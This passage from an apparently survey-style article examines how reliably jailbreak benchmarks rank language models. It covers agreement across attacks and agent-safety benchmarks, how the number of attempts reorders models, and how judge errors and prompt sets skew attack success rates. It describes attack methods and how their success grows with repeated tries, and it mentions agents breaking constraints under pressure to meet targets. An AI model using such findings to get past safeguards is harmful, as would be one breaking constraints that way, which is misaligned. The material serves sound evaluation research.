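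### An order that lasted a generation

The comparisons so far kept the models fixed and varied the attack. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, instead kept the attack prompts fixed and compared two generations of four model families. Professional testers wrote 363 harmful scenarios in English, each in a text-only version and a version with an image, and human translators translated them into Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers per language rated the responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), giving 52,272 ratings in total. Any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

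The table gives the share of ratings that counted as successes. The older models are Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen VL Plus and Pixtral 12B, and the newer ones are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Qwen Omni and Pixtral Large.

| Family | Older, English text (%) | Older, English image (%) | Newer, English text (%) | Newer, English image (%) | Newer, Spanish text (%) | Newer, Spanish image (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
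| Claude | 14.3 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| GPT | 30.1 | 8.4 | 17.7 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen | 31.9 | 45.4 | 30.5 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| Pixtral | 63.6 | 61.2 | 55.4 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 30.7 |

All four English columns give the same order, so W is exactly 1. Pixtral's success rate in English fell by about 12 points between generations, but it was still last. This is evidence that differences between developers persist from one model to the next, and that a ranking of older models can predict the order of their successors, as it did here for every pair in English.

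The evidence has limits because four models have only 24 possible orders, and the four English columns share their scenarios, so they are far from four independent confirmations. The gaps between families are also large. Claude and Pixtral differ by about 40 points in the newer English results, a difference almost any test could detect.

The Spanish results change the order. Qwen overtakes Pixtral as the most vulnerable family in both formats, and GPT-5 moves slightly ahead of Claude on text. Different people rated the two languages, but that can't easily explain the change, because a stricter panel would tend to raise the rates of all four models. Ford and colleagues found that role play and similar rhetorical techniques were less effective in Spanish, while attacks with explicit images were more effective. They attribute this to safety training that depends on English phrasing.

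Still, the reversals occur only between Claude and GPT and between Qwen and Pixtral. The first two do better than the other two in every column, and W for the four columns of newer models is 0.83. As in the 13-attack comparison, the division between stronger and weaker models is more consistent than the order within each group.

### Benchmarks that test different risks

Agreement between whole benchmarks is weaker, but also harder to interpret. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks for agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in the data the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench pressures the agent to meet a target and records whether it breaks ethical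 or legal constraints to do so.

For the eleven models with complete results, Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 and p = 0.94, so unrelated rankings would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time. W is lower than the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would average, and it implies an average ρ of −0.2. For example, Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, with a harm score of 0.74, and on ODCV-Bench, where it misbehaved in 67% of runs. But it was the safest on AgentDojo, with an ASR of 40%, whereas GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the hidden instructions every time.

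InjecAgent, one of the four benchmarks, gives almost no information about order, because ten of the eleven models had an ASR of zero and Grok 4.20 had 2%, which is one case out of 50. Across the four benchmarks, the published rates, rounded to two decimals, give a W of 0.15, or 0.19 after a correction for ties. Neither is evidence of agreement. With eleven models and four benchmarks, W would need to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a modest positive relationship.

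More importantly, these benchmarks measure different things. A model can refuse harmful requests from its user and still follow instructions hidden in a web page. Only AgentHarm is close to a jailbreak test, and even there the model received harmful tasks without a jailbreak. The disagreement between benchmarks is a good argument against a single "agent safety" score, but much weaker evidence that jailbreak attacks rank models differently.

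Agreement is considerably higher when the tests target the same behaviour. AgentDojo tests whether models obey hidden instructions in several simulated workplaces, such as a bank and a travel service. Li and colleagues compared the order of models across four of these workplaces and found τ between 0.76 and 0.92 after adjusting for ties, so at least 88% of the untied pairs of models had the same order in any two workplaces.

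In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar link between two tests of harmful compliance. They compared AgentHarm scores with the same models' resistance to 50 StrongREJECT requests under three jailbreak templates. After adjusting for general knowledge, as measured by two standard exams, ρ was 0.72 across 19 models. The agreement is more informative because AgentHarm involves tools and several steps, while StrongREJECT asks for text. But the 95% interval, based on resampling the developers, runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the true relationship could be anywhere from fairly weak to close to perfect.

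A study of small models shows that scoring can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 models with 124 million to four billion parameters on five test suites. AirBench covers violations of regulations and company policies, SALAD-Bench and HarmBench cover a wide range of harmful requests, Simple Safety Tests has 100 obviously dangerous prompts, and BBQ measures social bias. Except on BBQ, responses scored 1 if safe, 0 if harmful and 0.5 if ambiguous.

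Calculated from the published mean scores, ρ is 0.72 between AirBench and HarmBench, 0.57 between HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, and 0.32 between AirBench and SALAD-Bench. With 26 models, the first two are significant at the 5% level and the third isn't. The benchmarks seem to agree moderately, but part of the agreement may come from models that fail in the same way on all of them. GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, scored 0.59 on AirBench, ahead of Llama 3.2-3B at 0.53. Irrelevant text gets half marks for safety, and GPT-2 Small earned most of its score from such ambiguous responses, which made up 69% of its total.

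The ranking on AirBench depends heavily on whether ambiguous responses count as safe or unsafe. The two scoring rules produce rankings with a correlation of only 0.07, even though the models, prompts, responses and labels are the same. That is lower than the correlation between the AirBench and HarmBench rankings. OPT-125M, one of the smallest models, ranks second when ambiguous responses count as safe and last when they count as unsafe.

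This problem mostly affects weak models. Shaik and colleagues note that ambiguous labels are much rarer on AirBench for models with seven billion parameters or more. The problem also depends on the prompts. In a subset of 16 models, a model's rank spanned 7.4 places on average on HarmBench across six ways of treating ambiguous responses, but only 0.75 places on Simple Safety Tests, where few responses were ambiguous. None of the five suites compares jailbreak attacks, so the study provides little evidence on whether different attacks rank models in the same order, but it does show that two rankings can differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

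### Small panels

Most of these correlations rest on a dozen models or fewer, and correlations from so few models are unstable. For unrelated rankings of n models, the standard deviation of ρ is

1/√(n − 1),

or 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. At the 5% level, ρ must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant with seven models, and about 0.47 with 18. By this standard, even the correlation of 0.77 between PAIR and Jailbroken in the six-model table isn't significant, since six models require 0.89.

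This misled Wang and colleagues in their agent-safety audit. They compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they are safe. Across seven models, safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with specificity on R-Judge, the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless. They took this for a trade-off in which models that refused more harmful tasks also raised more false alarms.

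The correlation became +0.02 when the panel grew from seven models to 18, so the larger panel doesn't support that explanation, although an overcautious model might well do both. Unrelated rankings of seven models would give a correlation at least as strong as 0.64, positive or negative, about one time in seven. A quarter of random groups of seven from the 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a different choice of seven could have suggested the opposite explanation just as convincingly.

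Testing 18 models from eight developers didn't establish whether the correlation is positive or negative. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Models from the same developer often share training methods, so three of them add less information than three from different developers. Adding more versions from the same eight developers would therefore do little to narrow the range.

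## How the number of attempts changes the order

In the PAIR column of the six-model table, the attacker gets many tries at each harmful request, while the Jailbroken and Cipher columns count every response separately. The number of tries per request is the attempt budget. A larger budget raises the attack success rate against every model, but by different amounts, so a model that looks safer than another after one try can look much less safe after a hundred.

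### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an ASR with the survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors measure survival in a sample of patients to learn about all patients with the disease. A jailbreak test similarly uses a sample of requests to estimate the probability that an attack succeeds on a request from a larger population, under stated conditions and a stated definition of success. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand.

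Two success rates can support a claim about which model is safer if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. Accuracy depends largely on the judge and the choice of requests. A difference in the number of tries can be enough to make the quantities incomparable. Chouldechova and colleagues found well-known jailbreak papers that compare rates from different numbers of tries, which is like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

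The main example Chouldechova and colleagues give is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported an attack success rate of 89% for its new method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for an established rival. The rival method optimised a suffix for each request over 500 steps, and the researchers then scored a single response. The new method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to select the most promising of the 392, and passed that one to the judge. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, at least one of 392 responses succeeds 98% of the time. The two figures therefore don't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the suffixes the rival produced during optimisation.

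They also tested how much an attacker gains from repetition alone. They took 160 requests from a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, which makes a model's responses more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best method reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The unaltered requests reached only 31% in that comparison, but each was sent only once.

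The 83% shows that we learn little about an attack from its ASR over 50 tries unless the unaltered requests also get 50 tries. It isn't a measure of danger, since many of the 160 requests were fairly harmless, and the two studies used slightly different judges.

### From one try to many

Suppose a model complies with a particular prompt with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. It refuses once with probability 1 − p and refuses K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success in K tries is therefore

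1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01, this is 1% for one try and 63% for a hundred. A test set has many prompts with different probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and the expected success rate over K tries is the average

ASR@K = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K].

For K = 1, ASR@K is the mean of the per-prompt success probabilities. For larger K, it also depends on how much those probabilities vary between prompts, because a second success on the same prompt adds nothing. Among models with the same mean, ASR@K is highest when every prompt has the same probability, and it falls as the successes concentrate on fewer prompts.

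In the six-model table, Grok 4 has an ASR of 77% on PAIR and 3% on Jailbroken. By the same formula, if PAIR made 20 independent tries at equally difficult requests, a 7% chance of success per try would produce the 77%. PAIR's tries build on one another and 20 is only an example, but the scoring could turn a fairly small difference per try into a large difference between the columns.

### Two models that change places

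Suppose model A complies with every harmful prompt with probability 0.02. Model B complies with a tenth of the prompts with probability 0.5 and never complies with the rest. Their success rates are

A: 1 − 0.98^K

B: 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^K).

| Tries per prompt | Model A, ASR (%) | Model B, ASR (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 33.2 | 10.0 |
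| 100 | 86.7 | 10.0 |

A looks safer for the first five attempts, and B looks safer from the sixth on. B's attack success rate cannot exceed 10%, because 90% of the prompts never work on it, whereas A's approaches 100% as attempts increase.

Neither model is safer in general. If most misuse comes from people who try once and give up, B produces two and a half times as many harmful responses as A. Against someone willing to try a hundred times, A offers almost no protection. If each number of attempts were a column in a model-by-attack table, A and B would be incomparable, since each would be more robust in some columns. If attempts are independent, a model that is no more likely than another to comply with any individual prompt is at least as robust at every number of attempts, but a lower average compliance rate across prompts doesn't guarantee this.

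### Reversals in measured data

Real models show the same effect. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 HarmBench requests, 100 times each, to four open-weight models, using an attack that presents the request as code. They ran the test without a defence and then with SAGE, a published defence that tells the model to assess a request before answering it. The table gives the success rates in percent.

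| Model | No defence, 1 try | No defence, 100 tries | SAGE, 1 try | SAGE, 100 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 95 | 4.7 | 67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.6 | 92 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 96 | 1.8 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.7 | 97 | 0.2 | 15 |

Without a defence, Llama-3.3-70B is the least robust of the four models after one try, nine to eleven points behind the others, and the most robust after 100. Its lead after 100 tries is three to five requests, which is too small to establish that it is more robust than the others, but it is no longer behind them.

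With SAGE, the number of attempts hardly changes the order of the models, but it does change the gaps between them. The two Llama models are 1.5 points apart after one try, so a one-try ranking would treat them as nearly equal, but they are 45 points apart after 100 tries. The gap grows because Llama-3.1-8B's harmful responses were spread over more requests. It gave 469 harmful responses across 67 requests, about seven per request, while Llama-3.3-70B gave 316 across only 22, about 14 per request.

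The same can happen when testers compare defences. In a separate run on Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries and the LlamaGuard filter stopped 95.6%, so the filter let through almost twenty times as many harmful responses. But SAGE's advantage disappeared across 100 tries, when the attack succeeded on 12 requests with SAGE and 10 with the filter. Zhang and colleagues note that a gap of two requests is too small to rank the defences.

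The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini with one attack that randomly alters letters and capitalization and another that uses a trained model to write suffixes. The suffix attack did better on the first try, but the random attack had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random attack had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the suffix attack on 75.2%.

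*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger reversal, although its cause is less clear. The researchers tested two attacks on the open-weight model Vicuna with 50 requests. A fictional-scenario attack, which got one response per request, had an ASR of 32%. A rewriting attack, which could run five searches of up to five rounds each, had an ASR of 64%. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five responses, the fictional-scenario attack's ASR rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

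Both gaps are more than three standard errors wide, so the choice of 50 requests is unlikely to explain the reversal. But the second test also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, which left it with fewer starting points, so Nguyen and colleagues don't attribute the whole change to the number of responses. The result for the fictional scenario is easier to interpret because only the number of responses changed. If every request had been equally vulnerable, five tries with a 32% chance of success each would have given an ASR of 85%. The measured ASR of 66% suggests some requests were much harder than others.

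Nguyen and colleagues also repeated unaltered requests, this time at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. According to a judge that used StrongREJECT's criteria, Llama 2 7B complied with none of the 50 requests on the first try, which would give it a perfect robustness score of 100 in a one-try test. When they sent each request 100 times, the judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal manual check put the share at about 42%.

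### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Testing every model with thousands of tries per request is expensive, so several researchers have tried to predict success over many tries from smaller tests. The obvious method is to measure each prompt's success rate, p, and calculate the chance of at least one success in K tries as 1 − (1 − p)^K. This underestimates the risk because it treats a prompt with no observed successes as completely safe. A prompt with a true success probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries, but a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

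Feng and colleagues instead estimate how the probabilities vary over the whole set of prompts. They assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large K, the share of prompts that have never succeeded then shrinks in proportion to K^(−α). If testers have measured the success rate at n tries, the prediction for N tries is

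ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if the ASR is 80% at 100 tries and α is 0.4, the predicted ASR at 1,000 tries is 92%. A smaller α means more prompts have a success probability close to zero, so the ASR rises more slowly.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 tries per request to predict the result of 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

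An error of that size is small for a risk estimate but can still change a ranking. In one comparison, the method predicted attack success rates of 82.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 88.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, which made GPT-4.1-mini look clearly safer. The measured rates were nearly equal, at 88.6% and 88.0%.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no fixed power such as K^(−α) describes the curve. Biroli's model comes from the physics of particles that escape from traps. Each request has a barrier that a harmful response must cross, and each random variation of the prompt adds another barrier of random height. The probability of a harmful response is roughly

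p = e^(−a − h/T),

where a is the request's barrier, h is the barrier added by the variation, and T is the temperature. With these assumptions, fewer requests have a success probability extremely close to zero than under the beta distribution. The share of requests that still hold out therefore shrinks faster than a fixed power predicts, and the difference grows with the budget.

Biroli fitted this model to tests with up to 100 variations per prompt and used it to predict the results of 10,000 variations for two Qwen models. The predicted share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the beta model. The prediction remained accurate with a stricter judge. The experiments covered only models with three to nine billion parameters. They can't be used to rank these models, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the variations so that attacks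 succeeded at a similar rate on each. But like the example of A and B, the trap model implies that with the same average barrier, a wider spread between requests makes a language model weaker against few attempts and safer against many.

Researchers also disagree about what happens at the largest budgets. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that attack success grows slowly with the number of samples without prompt injection, but exponentially with it. Biroli also saw an exponential phase, but attributes it to the limited number of test requests. Once every request except the hardest has been jailbroken, the failure rate depends on that request alone and follows (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and K is the number of attempts. In Biroli's data, this phase began later when the test set was larger, which supports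 the explanation. However, Biroli tested only random variations of prompts, so prompt injection could still have an exponential effect of its own.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* covers four types of attack and uses a simpler curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. Model B's curve has this shape and levels off at 10%. A set of prompts with widely varying probabilities would produce a longer, slower rise.

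A fitted curve can also be inaccurate within the range that testers have measured. Zhang and colleagues fitted a version of the beta model that allows for requests that never succeed to their results for the code attack against SAGE. At 100 tries, the fitted curve gave 55.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with a measured 67%, and 9.3% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with a measured 15%. They explain that some requests succeeded on almost every try and many others only rarely, a pattern that a single beta distribution can't reproduce. They drew no conclusion about budgets above 100.

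This doesn't directly refute Feng and colleagues, because their formula starts from the measured rate and so always matches it at that point. But the formula could still be wrong about how fast the rate changes with more attempts. The successful predictions were all for models without an added defence, while the failed one was for a defended model, which is closer to how companies deploy models. For now, ranking models at 1,000 attempts requires testing them at or near that number, unless the models are far apart.

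### Whether a success repeats

Even when the best-of-K rate is high, a prompt that succeeded once may fail when reused. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) therefore count a prompt as successful only if all k evaluations return a harmful verdict. If each verdict is independently harmful with probability p, the prompt passes with probability p^k. A prompt with p = 0.9 passes ten evaluations in a row only 35% of the time.

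Monteuuis and colleagues applied this criterion to four attacks on five open-weight models. When they required ten harmful verdicts instead of one, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 points. PAIR's rate, for example, dropped from 96% to 80%. The decline disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it came from the judge changing its verdicts, not from models refusing on a second try. The order of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR ahead of a related search method and random variation last. The evidence for a stable order is limited, though, because the test set had only ten prompts, so a single changed result can move a rate by ten points.

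A model's responses can also vary at temperature zero, a setting meant to make them repeatable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. Responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. Different wording doesn't necessarily turn a refusal into compliance, but the one-try results in the six-model table, which also come from tests with random variation switched off, might not be exactly the same in a second run.

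The number of attempts can also overstate how much was tested. Zhang and colleagues found that their first 100 tries with the code attack were effectively one try repeated, because the prompt never changed and the temperature was zero. They reran the experiment at a temperature of 1. They recommend that testers report the number of distinct responses per request as a share of all tries. This share was at least 97% in their main results. A low share isn't always due to an error, since a filter may return the same refusal every time.

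### Curves instead of single rates

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a curve that shows how many requests an attack succeeds on as the number of tries grows. Testers don't need a separate experiment for each budget. If they store M tries for every request and kᵢ of the tries at request i succeed, the chance that a random selection of K tries includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − kᵢ, K) / C(M, K),

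where C(M, K) is the number of ways to choose K tries out of M. With three successes in 100 tries, the chance is 3% for one try and 27% for ten. The average over all requests gives the whole curve up to M tries, with no assumption about how the probabilities vary. This works for attacks whose tries are interchangeable. For adaptive attacks such as PAIR, testers have to keep the tries in order and report the share of requests broken after each round.

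The curve needs confidence intervals at every number of tries, especially for strong defences. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test of Gemma-2-9B with SAGE, the attack success rate at one try only fell from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the rate at 100 tries fell from 15% to 8%. With only about 20 harmful responses in 10,000, chance largely determines whether they are spread over eight requests or fifteen.

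A fair comparison also includes a curve for the unaltered requests under the same settings. Some attacks use far more computation per try than others, so a leaderboard should separately report how much computation it takes to find a jailbreak.

If one model's curve lies clearly below another's at every tested budget, the leaderboard can rank the two without choosing a budget. If the curves cross, it should report the number of attempts at which they do. In the example, it would list A as safer for up to five tries and B as safer from the sixth try on.

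## How judges and prompt sets change the order

The calculations for repeated attempts assumed the judge's verdicts were correct. But judges miss some successful attacks and count some failed ones as successes. If these errors are more common for some models than for others, the ranking can be wrong however many requests the testers use. The choice of requests can cause a similar problem, because some prompt sets include ordinary questions labeled as harmful.

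### The judge-error formula

Let α be the true success rate, the share of requests on which the attack really succeeds. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate, 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For model A, the judge's true positive rate (TPR) is 0.76 and its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.16. Out of 100 requests, it counts 38 of the 50 real successes and 8 of the 50 failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.46. For model B, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.30, so the judge counts 45 real successes and 15 failures, and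 the measured rate is 0.60. Model A therefore appears 14 points safer than model B, even though the two are equally robust.

The formula can also be written as

measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for every model, and TPR is above FPR, the measured rate rises with the true rate, so the expected order is correct even if the judge is far too harsh or too lenient. However, the gap between any two models is multiplied by TPR − FPR (Youden's J). With J = 0.6, a true gap of 10 points becomes 6, and testers need nearly three times as many requests to detect it. If TPR equals FPR, the verdicts give no information about the models, and if TPR is below FPR, the expected order is reversed.

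The order can also reverse when the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose A's true rate in the example is 0.7 instead of 0.5, making A 20 points less robust than B. A's measured rate is 0.58, still below B's 0.60. A would look safer until its true rate exceeded B's by more than 23 points.

False positives matter most for very robust models. If an attack really succeeds on 1% of requests, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the measured success rate is 5.85%, and about 85% of the counted successes are false. In the Jailbroken column of the six-model table, the unsafe rates of GPT-5, Claude-3.5 and Grok 4.1 are 1.18%, 0.93% and 0.90%. If the judge's false positive rate differed by 0.3 points between these models, that could change their order.

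### Correcting for judge error

Testers can correct a measured rate if people label a sample of the responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the judge's error rates from such a sample and solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

An uncorrected judge overstates true attack success rates below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and understates those above it. For model B, this threshold is 0.75, so the judge would make most models look less robust than they are.

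Human labels are expensive, but estimating the judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for the others can leave the ranking wrong. In the example, correcting both models with A's error rates gives 0.70 for A, which is right, and 0.73 for B, whose true rate is 0.50. The order is still wrong, and the false gap has grown from 2 points to 3.3. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction divides any mismatch between the models by J, so a weak judge enlarges the mismatch much more.

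Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, though the test measured knowledge, not safety. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Applying the same correction to both models in this subject could confidently rank the less accurate one higher. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison, but this loses much of the saving from a shared correction.

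Jailbreak studies rarely report judge errors by model, but there are signs that these errors differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response but rarely made that mistake with other models. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used two judges to score an attack on two later Claude models. The rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the GPT-based judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, which reverses their order.

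### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much such choices matter across whole benchmarks. They split each of five benchmarks into a prompt set and a scorer, which includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling a response unsafe. They scored the responses to every prompt set with every scorer, giving 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers rated the same response, so any difference between scorers came from the scoring.

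The study covered 13 open models. Four were standard instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, with seven to nine billion parameters. Three were "abliterated" versions, modified to remove refusals, and six were popular fine-tuned models, including some for finance and medicine.

The table shows how the five scorers rated the same responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

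| Scorer | Judge model | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Gives some level of answer | 97 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini | Doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | 45 |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o mini | Raises an ethical concern | 35 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | Scores at least 4 out of 5 for violating a policy | 29 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Contains specific harmful details | 12 |

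The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated almost every response unsafe on the other prompt sets too. Its scores barely differed between models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of the rankings.

With the prompt set fixed, the standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate across scorers had a median of 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9 across prompt sets when the scorer was fixed. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, was the most consistent across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 5.6 points. StrongREJECT's was the least consistent of the four remaining scorers, at 14.2.

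The models at both ends of the ranking hardly moved. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, ranged over nine positions, and two other fine-tuned models ranged over six. A buyer could therefore rule out those two abliterated models with any of these four scorers, but the choice between two fine-tuned models might depend on the benchmark.

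Agreement also varied by type of harm. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.85 for adult content and 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases. When a prompt asked how surveillance cameras could reveal private information, for example, some scorers penalized any substantive explanation, while others penalized only usable steps. Some also penalized a model for refusing and then explaining the topic.

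### Limits of the crossed experiment

The evidence that scorers matter more than prompts is weak. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, but tossing a coin for each model would give eight or more heads about 29% of the time. A test that also uses the size of the differences gave p = 0.05, but only in its one-sided form, which assumes in advance that scorers matter more. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

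The 15.5 and 9.9 points measure changes in the unsafe rate, not in the models' order. The experiment shows that the order changes across combinations, but these figures don't show whether scorers or prompts affect it more.

The experiment also had no human labels to check which scorer was right, and it didn't separate the effects of the judge model, the instructions and the threshold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell don't mention adding jailbreak attacks to the prompts. They didn't test frontier models, which have lower unsafe rates, so false positives could affect the ranking more.

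In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested six larger and newer models on 400 HarmBench requests, again without jailbreak attacks, and collected one response per request from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the responses with 12 differently worded instructions that all used the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on the wording.

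The order changed far less than the rates. The average Kendall's τ between two wordings was 0.89, so fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models switched order on average. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 wordings, and MiniMax M2 was the safest or tied for safest. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, with Claude having the lower rate under nine wordings, GLM-5 under two, and a tie under one. When Zhang divided the wordings among three judge models, the average τ fell to 0.74, which means about two of the 15 pairs switched order.

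Much of the effect came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. Changing the wording shifted their harmful-response rate by up to 39.6 points, but no other category's by more than 5.4. Dropping these requests might therefore stabilize the results more than finding a better judge would. Like Khan and Hadfield-Menell, Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording is most accurate.

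### Judges compared with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers gave four open models 100 HarmBench requests, both unaltered and under four attacks. People rated the responses from 1 to 5, and responses rated 3 or higher, meaning at least partial compliance, counted as harmful. The researchers tested four automatic judges on a sample in which half of the responses were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

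The judges' average accuracy was below 60% and depended on both the model and the attack. For unaltered requests, HarmBench's judge correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Such differences between models can reverse a ranking. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that the other three had all misjudged.

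False positives also add up when an attacker makes many attempts, since one false success is enough for a request to count as broken. The researchers found that an attack based on thousands of random variants looked strongest in one comparison and weakest after they corrected for false positives. False positives could also distort the PAIR column of the six-model table. Suppose PAIR made 20 independent tries per request and no response from GPT-5 or Grok 4.1 was really harmful. False positive rates per response of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 4.7% for Grok 4.1 would still produce their published success rates of 25% and 62%. This is an extreme case, but it shows that small judge errors can create a large gap between models after many tries.

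The near-chance accuracy doesn't apply to jailbreak tests as a whole, because the researchers saved labour by having people label only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful. People considered 1,437 of these, or 22%, harmful (the percentages are attached to the wrong groups in the paper). The sample leaves out nearly all the clear refusals, which are easy to judge. If 90% of the responses in a test were clear refusals and a judge got them all right, 55% accuracy on the rest would still give 95.5% overall.

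*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results on two other sets of human-labeled responses. JADES, the best of six scoring methods, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks the response against each one. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses in the first set and 95.2% of 330 in the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. HarmBench's judge, which also appears in the audit, agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of the first set.

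Easy refusals don't fully explain the difference, because the second set contains none. However, 78% of its responses were failed attacks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be right 78% of the time. The audit's responses were probably harder to judge, because they had all been convincing enough for another judge to flag them. Mu's results show that a good judge can be accurate on jailbreak responses, but they are weak evidence that rankings are reliable, because all the responses in the second set came from GPT-4o mini and can't show whether the judge's errors differ between models.

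### Guidelines for each question

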